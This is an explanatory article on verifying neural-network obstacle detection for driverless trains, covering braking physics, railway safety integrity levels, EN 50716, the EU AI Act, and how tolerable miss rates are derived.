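# Neural network verification for autonomous trains: safety assurance of perception and control

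## What a driverless train must see, and how railways define safety

Neural network verification for autonomous trains means showing that the trained software in a driverless train meets the railway's safety requirements. Most of that software uses data from cameras and other sensors at the front of the train to detect obstacles on the track ahead, such as a person, a car or a fallen tree. On an ordinary line, the driver watches for these obstacles. For this task, most engineers developing driverless trains use neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from example data instead of following written instructions.

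Railway safety rules come from an older kind of engineering. They suit components with a calculable failure rate and logic that a second engineer can read, and a trained neural network has neither. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) at the train manufacturer Alstom state in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it.

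### Grades of Automation, and why metros are a poor guide

Railways classify automation by Grade of Automation (GoA). At GoA1, a driver drives the train and onboard equipment guards against mistakes. A GoA2 train accelerates, holds its speed and stops at platforms by itself, but a driver stays in the cab to watch the track and handle problems. GoA3 removes the driver but keeps an attendant on board for doors and emergencies. At GoA4, the train carries no staff.

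GoA2 is settled technology even on main lines. The EU's 2023 technical rules specify it comprehensively, as Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues (2026) note in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results*. GoA3 is a bigger step than the numbering suggests, because from that grade a machine has to take over the driver's task of looking for obstacles, as the Siemens engineer Zeller (2025) explains in *safe.trAIn*, a talk on the German research project of that name. On open lines such machines are still being tested, although Claij (2026) reports in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* that the partners in the German project AutomatedTrain have shown GoA4 to be technically possible on regular track.

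Driverless metros, however, have run for decades. Honolulu has one, and Mcmurray (2026), in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, lists others across Europe, Asia, Canada, Australia, South America and the Middle East. Their record is weak evidence for open lines because a metro can run for thirty years without an accident and never have to recognise a person on the rails. Platform screen doors and secured tracks keep people and objects away, so designers can neglect unexpected obstacles, as Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) note in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, therefore reject metros as a reference for open lines, except for a few selected safety objectives.

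Gurnik and colleagues planned their tests on a Czech branch line that runs for about 20 km between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov. It has several unprotected level crossings, and road vehicles or wandering animals may be on the track. Regional lines like this have no barrier beside the rails and often carry both freight and passengers. Fencing them all would solve much of the problem, but Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, considers fencing economically unjustifiable on main lines.

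Accident figures show what a driverless train most needs to detect. Tagiew, who works at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, cites EU statistics for 2021 in which moving trains striking people accounted for 64.5% of railway deaths, level crossing accidents for 34.3%, and collisions between trains and everything else for 1.2%. These figures exclude suicides, of which there are more than 2,000 a year. According to Zeller, the perception system must detect people on the track, to protect them, and heavy obstacles such as trees, rocks, cars and landslides, to protect the passengers.

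### The chain on board

Railways already trust train protection, which in Europe increasingly means the European Train Control System (ETCS). Trackside equipment sends the train its speed limits and the point it must not pass. Several times a second, the on-board computer calculates how far the train would travel if the emergency brake came on now. If that distance is too long, ETCS commands the brake, whatever the driver is doing. The EU Agency for Railways' *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) compares this function to a parachute. It protects only against signalling errors, because ETCS has data on speed limits and stopping points but not on obstacles such as a cow on the track.

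Automatic train operation works on top of ETCS. ERA (2024) defines it as the subsystem that performs some or all of the duties of a driver or attendant, such as regulating speed, stopping accurately, and opening and closing doors. In the Czech design, a driving module combines ETCS data, a digital map, the train's position and the perception system's reports to produce traction and braking commands. These commands always stay within the ETCS limits, so a mistake in the driving module cannot carry the train past a stopping point that ETCS is supervising, but it can still cause a collision with an obstacle such as a tree.

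The new part of a driverless train is its perception network, a neural network that turns sensor data into statements about the scene, for example that a person is standing 300 m ahead. The data come from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and sometimes radar or infrared sensors. Another module compares these statements with the train's path and decides what to do. Gleirscher and colleagues argue that engineers can specify, build and certify this second module by conventional methods, so only the detection needs new ones. Some researchers also study control networks, which directly set traction or braking or make a driving decision, so this division between conventional and new methods does not apply to them.

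A train cannot swerve, so it can only sound its horn or brake. Unnecessary braking also causes problems. Tagiew notes that on many main-line trains nobody can release the emergency brake until the train has fully stopped, which causes jams and can damage the vehicle. A detector that triggers the brakes for every shadow is therefore useless in service, even if it never misses a person.

*D38.4* (2026), a report from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, describes a working Dutch passenger train that already has the full chain, including stereo cameras, lidar and a collision avoidance system. A control centre in Utrecht can drive the train remotely when the conditions for GoA4 no longer hold. The partnership's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) separates four modules (driving, mission processing, the data repository and perception) and leaves the analysis of perception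 to a separate work package.

### Why distance makes rail harder than road

Steel wheels on steel rails roll with little resistance and grip poorly. A train that brakes from speed v at a constant deceleration b travels

d = v² / (2b)

before it stops. A reasonable value for b is 0.7 m/s². In ERA's worked example of a three-coach passenger train the brakes nominally deliver about 1.2 to 1.3 m/s², and the safety factors for variation between brakes and for wet rails cut that to roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The same example allows 3.5 seconds for the brakes to build up force, during which the train covers extra ground.

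| Speed | Braking distance at 0.7 m/s² | Extra distance in 3.5 s of build-up | Width of a person at the braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 88 m | 39 m | 43 pixels |
| 80 km/h | 353 m | 78 m | 11 pixels |
| 120 km/h | 794 m | 117 m | 5 pixels |
| 160 km/h | 1,411 m | 156 m | 3 pixels |

The last column assumes a camera whose image is 4,096 pixels wide and spans 30 degrees. At 800 m, the image covers a width of about 430 m, so each pixel covers about 10 cm and a person half a metre wide fills about five pixels. Heavier trains need more distance to stop. *A Review of Vision-Based On-Board Obstacle Detection and Distance Estimation in Railways* puts the stopping distance of a freight train with 2,000 tonnes of cargo at about 700 m from only 80 km/h, twice the figure in the table. According to the same review, detection up to 200 m is enough on roads. At that distance, the same person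 would be 19 pixels wide.

*High-Precision Low-Cost Gimballing Platform for Long-Range Railway Obstacle Detection* (Hajj Assaf, von Einem and colleagues, 2022) describes the limits of other sensors. Ordinary stereo cameras measure depth well only to about 80 m. Lidar dense enough to outline an object typically reaches less than 300 m. Radar reaches past 1,000 m but detects only large objects and reflective materials such as metal. A thermal camera detects a warm body at night but misses a fallen tree that is the same temperature as its surroundings. The paper proposes combining sensors and aiming a narrow laser at whatever the camera flags. This is sensible, but the laser then depends on the camera detecting the object first.

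Human drivers do not manage these distances either. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects the published measurements. In German field experiments, the median distance at which drivers noticed a person was 240 m by day and under 60 m at night. A train braking at 0.7 m/s² can stop within 240 m only from about 66 km/h or less, even ignoring the time the braking force takes to build up. Late detection still has some value. Tagiew gives the example of a train at 130 km/h that approaches a stranded car and brakes at 1 m/s². It must start braking 652 m away to stop in time. If it starts at 350 m, about as far away as the people in the car can hear the horn, it hits the car at about 88 km/h, but they have eleven seconds to get out first.

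The system must also know which track is its own, because people beside the line and trains on the next track are normal. At 800 m the two rails of a standard-gauge track are about 14 pixels apart in the image described above, and in a curve a small error in estimated distance is enough to place an object on the wrong track. On-board systems therefore usually find the rails first and search for obstacles only in the region around them, as *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes. This saves computation, but if the track detector follows the wrong pair of rails, the system can discard a correctly detected person as irrelevant. Gleirscher and colleagues argue that results from self-driving cars do not carry over directly because trains must match obstacles to tracks and detect them at longer distances.

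### What a neural network is

To a computer an image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, that give the strength of red, green and blue. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic on these numbers. Its basic unit takes some inputs x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the results together with a constant c, and in the commonest design replaces a negative total by zero:

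output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c)

Many such units side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Networks for images usually apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. The last layer of an object detector produces numbers that engineers read as boxes, each with a position and a score for every type of object, such as person or road vehicle. If a score passes a threshold, the system reports an object of that type. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

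The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a large perception model has tens of millions of them or more. No one sets them by hand. They start as random values or as the parameters of a network trained on other images. A program then feeds the network pictures in which people have marked the objects, and a formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the marks. The program uses calculus to find how each parameter affects the loss, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the parameters. The network is then a fixed function, so the same picture always produces the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences.

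Developers keep some of the marked pictures out of training so that they can measure performance on images that were not used to set the parameters. In *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring*, Dominguez Sanchez, Diaz Ortiz and colleagues (2025) split a public German railway dataset of 1,534 marked frames into 70% for training, 15% for validation (comparing design choices) and 15% for the final test. Their system uses a single camera image to estimate the distance to objects up to 250 m away. In validation, the average error of one of its modules was about 10 m for objects nearer than 50 m and about 75 m for objects beyond 200 m. They attribute this to the data, which contained many more near objects than far ones. The larger errors came from a shortage of examples at the distances where a train needs them, not from a mistake in the code.

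Engineers can write the rules themselves for some parts of the task, and the safe.trAIn design includes an object detector without AI. But a person on the track may be standing, crouching, lying down, half hidden by a signal post or five pixels wide in the rain, and no one has managed to specify what all these images have in common. Zeller assumes that only machine learning can currently do the job. Thomas and Conrad explain that the training data then end up defining the task, with whatever gaps and ambiguities they contain, and that a reviewer who inspects the finished network finds parameters that match no particular requirement.

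### Hazard rates, safety cases and operating conditions

Railways express a safety target as a tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest rate of dangerous failures per hour that a railway accepts for a function. For obstacle detection, the dangerous failure is the false negative, in which the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is there. The standards group these rates into four safety integrity levels (SILs) and also prescribe, for each level, how rigorously engineers must develop and check the function. The first two columns below come from Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, and the third converts the rates into years of continuous operation.

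| Safety integrity level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour and function | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 years |

The on-board part of ETCS has a THR of 10⁻⁹ per hour for failing to command the brakes when it should. On the Copenhagen Metro, train speed control is SIL 4 and door management is SIL 3. Experts disagree about which SIL obstacle detection should have.

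Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare these rates with the 80 to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. Accuracy per picture and failures per hour are different measures, but a rough conversion shows the size of the gap. A network that processes ten pictures a second processes 36,000 an hour, and at 99% accuracy it misjudges about 360 of them. Most of these errors would do no harm, since the track is usually clear and a train takes many pictures of an obstacle as it approaches. But successive pictures look much alike, and a network that misses a person in one will quite likely miss them in the next, so multiplying the error rates together does not give the chance of missing them in every picture.

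Railways justify their trust in a system with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For conventional software, much of the evidence comes from people tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Thomas and Conrad observe that many of the arguments for a trained network involve uncertainty, and they advise developers to write the safety case alongside the system and use it to guide design decisions.

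The technical term for the "stated use" is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the line, speed, weather, light and types of object for which the designers intend the system to work. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues use an example from a factory, where a network inspects photographs of welds. Its ODD limits the brightness of the image, allows a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and lets the part sit up to 5 mm out of place. The ODD of a railway line is harder to define because nobody can specify the weather that precisely, but the designers do control the speed. Lowering the speed limit from 120 km/h to 40 km/h cuts the braking distance to a ninth, and with it the distance at which the network has to recognise a person.

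Verification means showing, by proof, analysis or test, that a component meets its stated requirements. Suppose the network must still detect a person when the picture becomes up to 10% darker. Testers would darken a few thousand pictures of people by several amounts each and count the misses. They would learn how the network behaves on those pictures and could estimate how it behaves on similar ones. In formal verification, they would take one picture and prove mathematically that no darkening between 0 and 10% makes the network miss the person, including amounts that nobody tested. The proof covers only that picture and that kind of change, so a picture of a different person needs another proof.

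Both usually take place before the train enters service. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the network's inputs or outputs while the train is moving. It might measure the brightness of each image and slow the train when dusk takes the camera outside its ODD. Out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data, are harder to catch because the designers cannot list them in advance. A monitor also has to raise the alarm while there is still room to brake, which at 120 km/h means about 900 m before the obstacle, allowing for brake build-up time.

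## European approval rules and what they ask of a neural network

A manufacturer that wants to run a driverless train in the EU must convince several organisations in turn, none of which has a rulebook for perception networks. Its engineers write the safety case, and an independent assessor examines it. A notified body, a testing organisation designated by an EU country, checks the train against the technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs), the EU's common technical rules for railways. The EU Agency for Railways or a national safety authority then authorises the vehicle.

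### The standards and the assessor

Three standards from CENELEC, Europe's electrotechnical standards committee, govern the engineering. EN 50126 covers a system from first concept to scrapping and specifies when engineers must look for hazards, set safety targets and check that they have met them. EN 50129 covers safety-related electronics for signalling and specifies what the safety case must contain. EN 50716 covers software and replaces separate standards for signalling software (EN 50128) and on-board software (EN 50657). The Slovak standards office, ÚNMS SR, scheduled both older standards for withdrawal on 30 October 2026 (*Railway Applications*, 2024).

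Much of EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), consists of tables in which CENELEC rates techniques for each SIL and for "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1. The possible ratings are mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, neutral and "Not Recommended". In the table on software architecture, artificial intelligence and machine learning share one row, rated neutral at basic integrity and Not Recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

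A developer may still use a technique with that rating after recording the reasons in the project's quality assurance plan. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, writing about the older standards in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, repeat another paper's claim that railway standards expressly forbid AI above SIL 1. EN 50716 discourages AI from SIL 1 upward but does not prohibit it at any level.

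The larger obstacle is the assessor's discretion. For SIL 3 and 4, CENELEC approves certain combinations of architectural techniques. One combines defensive programming, diverse programming (separate teams write the same function independently), fully defined interfaces, a structured design method and one further technique from a short list. The assessor has to accept an approved combination and checks only that the developer applied it correctly. If the developer justifies a different set, the assessor "may find this acceptable". No approved combination includes AI, so a supplier with a perception network has to persuade the assessor with a written rationale. Nobody has standardised what that rationale should contain, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about the same train.

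EN 50716 does discuss AI in Annex C, in about two pages of background that contain no requirements. There CENELEC separates the trained network from the software around it. The program that defines the network, the training algorithm and the computer platform are conventional software, and developers can build them to the standard. For the trained result, CENELEC lists four problems that it is not confident anyone can solve with existing techniques or with those now under development:

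- The training data must be complete enough that a situation missing from them is unlikely to occur in service.
- Testers cannot know how much of the trained software their tests have covered, and cannot fall back on analysing its structure.
- The network only approximates the intended function, so someone has to check that it learned the right one.
- Tiny changes to a picture can completely change the result, because the network has learned correlations and not causes.

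Mathematicians can compute guaranteed bounds on a small network's outputs, so CENELEC's claim that nobody can analyse the structure is too strong for networks of that size. EN 50716 also highly recommends formal proof at SIL 3 and 4, so such methods would have a place in the standard if they worked on networks of realistic size. But the annex gives suppliers no procedure to follow, concluding that "any form of generally-recognized good practice has yet to emerge".

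CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment from April 2026, will change little for obstacle detection. It restructures the pages on AI and adds guidance on AI tools, including generative AI, that help people develop software, but it introduces no new technical requirements. Comments were due by 26 June 2026, and CENELEC lists April 2027 as the publication date. The scope in *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, limits the new examples of AI use to areas that are not critical to safety.

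### Three ways to accept a risk

The software standard covers how engineers build a system, while the EU's Common Safety Method, Regulation 402/2013, covers how a company shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company that proposes a significant change to the railway must identify the hazards and use one of three methods to justify accepting each of them.

A manufacturer can follow a code of practice, which is a set of rules that the railway sector widely recognises and that controls the hazard in question. If it builds its seats to the European fire standard for trains, for example, it does not have to calculate the risk from a burning seat. It can also compare its design with a reference system, which is a similar system that has proved safe in use under similar operating and environmental conditions. Or it can estimate the risk explicitly by working out how often the hazard would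 lead to an accident and how serious the accident would be, and comparing the result with a criterion for acceptable risk. An independent assessment body reviews the reasoning.

Codes of practice and reference systems save most of the work on ordinary projects, but they barely help with a perception network. According to Thomas and Conrad, no industry has a universally accepted set of rules for safety-critical machine learning. Some individual railway rules still apply, but only as inputs to an explicit risk estimate.

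The driverless metro is also unsuitable as a reference system because its track is protected. A human driver would be a better comparison because every open line already has one, and Thomas and Conrad report that the industry is discussing this comparison. But there is no agreed figure for how well drivers detect obstacles, and the choice of figure can make the resulting target strict or lenient.

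That leaves explicit risk estimation, which produces a numerical target and usually a SIL. With a SIL, the manufacturer must again apply EN 50716. Engineers can estimate a relay's failure rate from how relays wear out, but a software fault is a design mistake, present from the first day, that causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur. The standards therefore prescribe a development process for each SIL, on the assumption that a stricter process leaves fewer mistakes. A perception network cannot go through that process as it stands.

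### Where a trained network fails the software rules

Thomas and Conrad describe three problems: traceability, coverage and verification. They take them from a paper on aircraft software by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel.

Traceability is the link between each requirement and the code that fulfils it. EN 50716 highly recommends it at SIL 1 and 2 and makes it mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. If a train must brake when it exceeds the speed limit by more than 5 km/h, a reviewer can find the line of code that compares the two speeds. But if a neural network must recognise a person crouching between the rails 300 m away, no parameter in it corresponds to crouching, rails or 300 m. Training adjusted all the parameters together, and most of them affect many different outputs.

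Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the software. Every combination of component tests that CENELEC approves, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, includes a coverage check. Testers first check that each requirement has tests. This step fails for a neural network, because most of its requirements exist only implicitly, in the training pictures. Testers then check that the tests have run all the code, since code that no requirement-based test reaches may do something nobody asked for.

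This check is useless for a network because it is far too easy to pass. The program that runs a typical network consists of a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative totals with zero. A single picture, even of random noise, sends data through all of them. Some of the millions of totals will be positive and others negative, so the same picture also exercises both outcomes of the program's main decision. One picture can therefore bring coverage close to 100%, although CENELEC warns developers that high coverage is usually difficult to achieve. The figure gives no information about whether the network detects people.

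Path coverage, another criterion in the standard, has the opposite problem. A path is one complete sequence of decisions through the program. If each unit's total can be positive or negative, a tiny network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ paths, or about 10⁹⁰, and no test campaign could run a meaningful share of them.

Verification is difficult because it relies on human review. A reviewer of ordinary software reads the design and the code and judges whether they are accurate, consistent and complete. A reviewer of a trained network would have to read millions of decimal numbers and could not tell a good one from a bad one. Thomas and Conrad accept that tests on separate data can meet some of the standard's verification objectives, so they call these objectives partially achievable.

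All three problems recur with each update. EN 50716 requires impact analysis for software maintenance at SIL 3 and 4. For ordinary software, engineers use this analysis to identify the components a change affects and concentrate new tests there. But retraining a network to fix one kind of error can shift all of its parameters slightly, including those that worked well on other scenes, so it is safest to assume that the whole test campaign must be repeated.

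### Dividing the operating conditions into small domains

Thomas and Conrad's reply begins by separating two kinds of requirement. Conventional methods suit requirements for the computer and the program that runs the network, such as response time. The other requirements describe what the network has to recognise. To write these down, Thomas and Conrad adopt the micro operational design domain, an idea from Schleiss and colleagues. Developers divide the operational design domain into very small domains, each with its own requirement. One domain might cover an adult standing on straight track, 200 to 300 m away, at dusk in light rain.

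For each domain, developers check that the training data contain enough suitable examples and then test the network on separate ones. The assessor gets a list of written requirements, each with its own data and test results. Such a list would reveal gaps that are not visible in an overall accuracy figure, such as too few pictures of distant people. Thomas and Conrad also suggest linking each requirement to particular parts of the network by using explanation methods, which estimate what contributed to a network's output.

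The plan improves traceability and solves much of the requirements side of coverage, but it creates a large number of domains. Six kinds of weather, four levels of light, five distance bands, four postures and four track layouts already give 1,920. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses at most 1% of the people in one domain, testers need about 300 independent pictures with no misses. Testing every domain would therefore require about 576,000 pictures of people on railway tracks. The public German dataset that Dominguez Sanchez and colleagues used has 1,534 marked frames. Simulated pictures could make up the difference, but testers would then have to show that the network responds to them as it does to real ones.

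A finer division also doesn't help with conditions the developers never thought of. For example, if nobody listed low sun reflecting off wet rails, it won't appear in any domain or test.

The link from requirements to parts of the network is the weakest step. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues caution that explanations of a model's reasoning produced after training may not match what the model does. They believe the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation today is to use a model that people can understand by design, such as a decision tree. Nobody has built a competitive obstacle detector for camera images with such a model.

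Thomas and Conrad know of no accepted way to measure structural coverage for a neural network. They expect their measures to bring a single network to roughly basic integrity, or perhaps to a first level of safety integrity, which is not enough for most safety-critical uses. The surrounding system has to provide the rest, for instance through a second detector of a different kind, a runtime monitor or a comparison with a map. EN 50716 already provides for some of this. It highly recommends diverse programming at SIL 3 and 4 and, at every SIL, recommends a "safety bag", an independent monitor that keeps a system from entering an unsafe state.

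### What the EU AI Act requires of trains

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places strict requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, including safety components of products that need independent approval under other EU laws. An obstacle detector on a main-line train fits that description. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues correctly write that many railway applications are high-risk. They add that this classification imposes stringent requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight, but for main-line trains the requirements do not follow directly from it.

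The reason is Article 2(2). Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices, and makers of high-risk AI for these products must generally meet the Act's requirements. Section B mostly covers transport, including aircraft, cars and trains (through the rail interoperability directive, 2016/797). For high-risk systems in Section B products, only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 apply, plus three articles on supervised test environments once the sector's own law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. That list excludes Articles 8 to 15, which contain the requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows the current wording beside the original. The 2024 text already contained the exemption, so the 2026 amendments do not explain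 the misreading.

Railways come under Article 106 instead, which adds a paragraph to the interoperability directive. Under that paragraph, as given in the European Commission's *Article 106* (text consolidated on 27 July 2026), the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain further acts, including TSIs, about AI safety components. The duty therefore falls on the Commission. A train supplier will have to comply only when a new TSI contains such requirements, in whatever form they then take. A future TSI for GoA3 and GoA4 would be the natural place for them.

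"Taken into account" is a weak instruction compared with the one for machinery. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B and ordered the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. There is no such order or deadline for railways.

The same regulation changed the dates in Article 113. Articles 102 to 110, including the railway provision, have applied since 27 July 2026, so the Commission must already consider the requirements when it writes new railway rules. The classification rule for products in Annex I, which formally classifies an obstacle detector as high-risk, applies only from 2 August 2028.

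The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Obstacle detection clearly meets this test. A control network that only saves energy by choosing when to coast is a harder case. Under the recitals, systems intended solely for performance optimisation or automation have no safety function, but such a network could still qualify if its failure would endanger someone. A supplier could argue that a failure would endanger no one because ETCS enforces the speed limits.

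Under a new Article 60a, EU countries may now allow developers to test high-risk AI in Section B products under real-world conditions. A country that does so must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it, and the developer must agree a test plan with the responsible authority. The tests are meant to check conformity with the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A railway project could therefore test its system against those requirements on real lines years before they bind anyone in the sector.

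The Act's high-risk rules seem not to cover metros, and may not cover trams. The interoperability directive excludes both, along with local networks that are functionally separate from the main railway, so Section B does not cover them through that directive. Annex III of the Act lists further high-risk uses, including safety components in road traffic management, but its entry on infrastructure does not mention railways. On this reading, a metro's obstacle detector is not high-risk under the Act, and national approval rules set its requirements. The position of trams is less clear because they share the street with cars.

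### Standards that railways borrow

Until the railway has rules of its own, developers take what they can from other documents.

| Document | Field | What a railway developer can use |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Road vehicles | Ways to deal with unsafe outputs of AI components, and general guidance on system architecture |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Safety-related systems in general | A description of AI in three stages (acquiring data, learning from them, producing outputs) and safeguards against AI-specific faults |
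| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Safety-related systems in general | More detailed guidance, still under development in September 2026 |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | Autonomous products, with examples mostly from cars | A list of topics for the safety case, from sensing to braking |
| DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (2025) | Railways | A taxonomy for describing the ODD of a fully automated train |

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the technical report in the second row, discusses how far IEC 61508 applies to AI. IEC 61508 is the general safety standard behind the SIL system. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, the report also finds code coverage inapplicable to AI, as do Thomas and Conrad. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements that a supplier could certify against.

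Haxthausen and colleagues consider ANSI/UL 4600 the first document comprehensive enough to serve, after modification, as a basis for certifying autonomous trains. They argue that freight trains, metros and trams could pass an evaluation under the standard, but high-speed passenger trains could not. Developers who use the standard have to replace much of its material on cars. For instance, its sections on interaction with people concern city streets, while people encounter trains mainly at platforms, level crossings and work sites.

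The only document in the table written for railways comes from the safe.trAIn project. The German standards institute DIN was a partner, and Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) wrote the final report on its share of the work, which ended in March 2025. They state that no concrete standards or established development processes existed for AI-based perception. The project produced two specifications, one for terminology (DIN DKE SPEC 99002) and the one for ODDs. DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* covers operating conditions for applications such as automatic train operation, and draws partly on the car industry. It helps a supplier state where a train may drive itself, but doesn't cover how well the perception network must work there.

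Railways do not yet widely recognise any of these documents as a code of practice, so a supplier cannot use them to take the shortcut under the Common Safety Method. The supplier can still cite them to show that its methods match the best available elsewhere, and the assessment body decides how much weight to give that evidence.

Suppliers face a similar task outside the EU. Britain kept the Common Safety Method after leaving the EU, so the same three ways of accepting a risk apply there, but the AI Act does not. In the United States, the federal rules for processor-based signal and train control require a railway to show with high confidence that a new product does not increase the risk above that of the previous situation, which is similar to the European comparison with a reference system. For a driverless train, the previous situation includes a driver, so the American approach also depends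 on knowing how well drivers detect obstacles.

In September 2026, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at Alstom wrote that these strict standards and regulations have kept AI out of safety-critical railway functions. Most of the uses they describe are in maintenance, such as predicting faults in track circuits and point machines, or finding defects in photographs of wheels. A wrong answer in these uses leads to an unnecessary inspection or a late repair, and other safeguards protect the train. They believe no error is acceptable when detecting an obstacle on the rails, and they report growing pressure from all sides for clearer requirements.

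## How reliable obstacle detection has to be

No detector finds every obstacle, so an approval authority must decide how many misses it will accept. Engineers have proposed several limits in different units, including 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour and a 1% probability of failure on demand, which means that the system may miss one obstacle in a hundred. Comparing these two limits requires knowing how often a train meets an obstacle, which railways do not systematically record.

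### Where the targets come from

The figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour comes from a 2018 paper by Rangra and colleagues. Those who use this figure also cite ATO-RISK, a German research project on acceptable risk for driverless trains. They class it as SIL 3, although it is exactly on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

*Risk Analysis for Automatic Train Operation* (Braband, Kinas and colleagues, 2023) describes how ATO-RISK worked. The team listed the functions of a driverless train and asked what kind of accident each failure could cause. A matrix in a German signalling standard grades accidents by typical type, erring towards the more severe. The team then allowed for barriers (anything else that might prevent the accident) and derived a tolerable failure rate. They chose this partly qualitative method because Germany lacks the data for a fully numerical one. According to Thomas and Conrad, the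 resulting targets range from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases.

The required reliability depends on the situation. For trains entering a station, Braband and colleagues adopt the driverless Nuremberg metro's rule that the system must detect a ball 30 cm across, which corresponds to SIL 1. For trains that pass a platform without stopping, they require a separate risk analysis because they consider the speeds too different from a metro's.

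The required reliability also depends on which people the calculation includes. For open track, Braband and colleagues leave out trespassers and suicides, because German law already bans people from the tracks and they treat that law as a code of practice that controls the risk. They still recommend detecting these people as well as possible, but without a numerical target. The calculation still includes playing children, disabled people, track workers and anyone who has slipped down a bank. The exclusion removes many of the people whom trains hit, but it hardly changes the network's task, because a camera cannot tell a trespasser from a lost walker.

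The 1% target comes from safe.trAIn, the German project on a driverless regional train. Zeller says the partners wanted a system "overall as good as driver" and based the figure on ATO-RISK "and further analysis". He presents the target as a comparison with a reference system, whereas Thomas and Conrad list it under explicit risk estimation. These are different legal routes to approval and need different evidence. ATO-RISK is thus a source for all three answers, which differ mostly because people have interpreted it differently.

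### What the European analysis requires

Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025; D8.3, published April 2026) covers the modules that drive the train and decide how to react to incidents. The analysts found no existing system similar enough to use as a reference, so they estimated most risks explicitly. They started from the EU's design criteria for technical failures: 10⁻⁹ per hour if a failure could directly kill many people, and 10⁻⁷ per hour if it could directly kill someone in an accident affecting very few people. They then allowed higher rates wherever an independent barrier outside the module reduced the risk.

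After this step, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour for choosing a considered response to an incident and for regulating traction and braking, and 10⁻⁶ per hour for sounding the horn. The module that reacts to incidents also has a "reflexive" reaction, but the final list contains no rate for it.

The analysts warned that reaction is hard to separate from detection, which another work package was to analyse. The project ended on 31 May 2026, according to Europe's Rail's *TE06 Enabler 6*, apparently without publishing the detection analysis. This is a serious gap, because a reaction module does nothing if the perception network wrongly reports a clear track. A limit of 10⁻⁷ for reaction suggests a similar limit for detection, unless the analysts can find a barrier that justifies a looser one.

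D8.3 accepts physical preconditions as barriers, and the rarity of obstacles is the obvious candidate. For example, if the holding brake fails at a station, the train rolls away only if the track slopes. Similarly, a failed obstacle detector causes a collision only if something is on the track.

### Converting between the units

The rarity of obstacles connects the two kinds of target:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

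A demand here is a dangerous obstacle in the train's path. If a train meets one every 1,000 hours and fails to detect 1% of them, it has a dangerous failure every 100,000 hours on average, or 10⁻⁵ per hour.

| Average time between dangerous obstacles | Hazard rate if the system misses 1% | Share it may miss to meet 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 10⁻⁴ per hour | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1 in 10,000 |
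| 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 1 in 10 |

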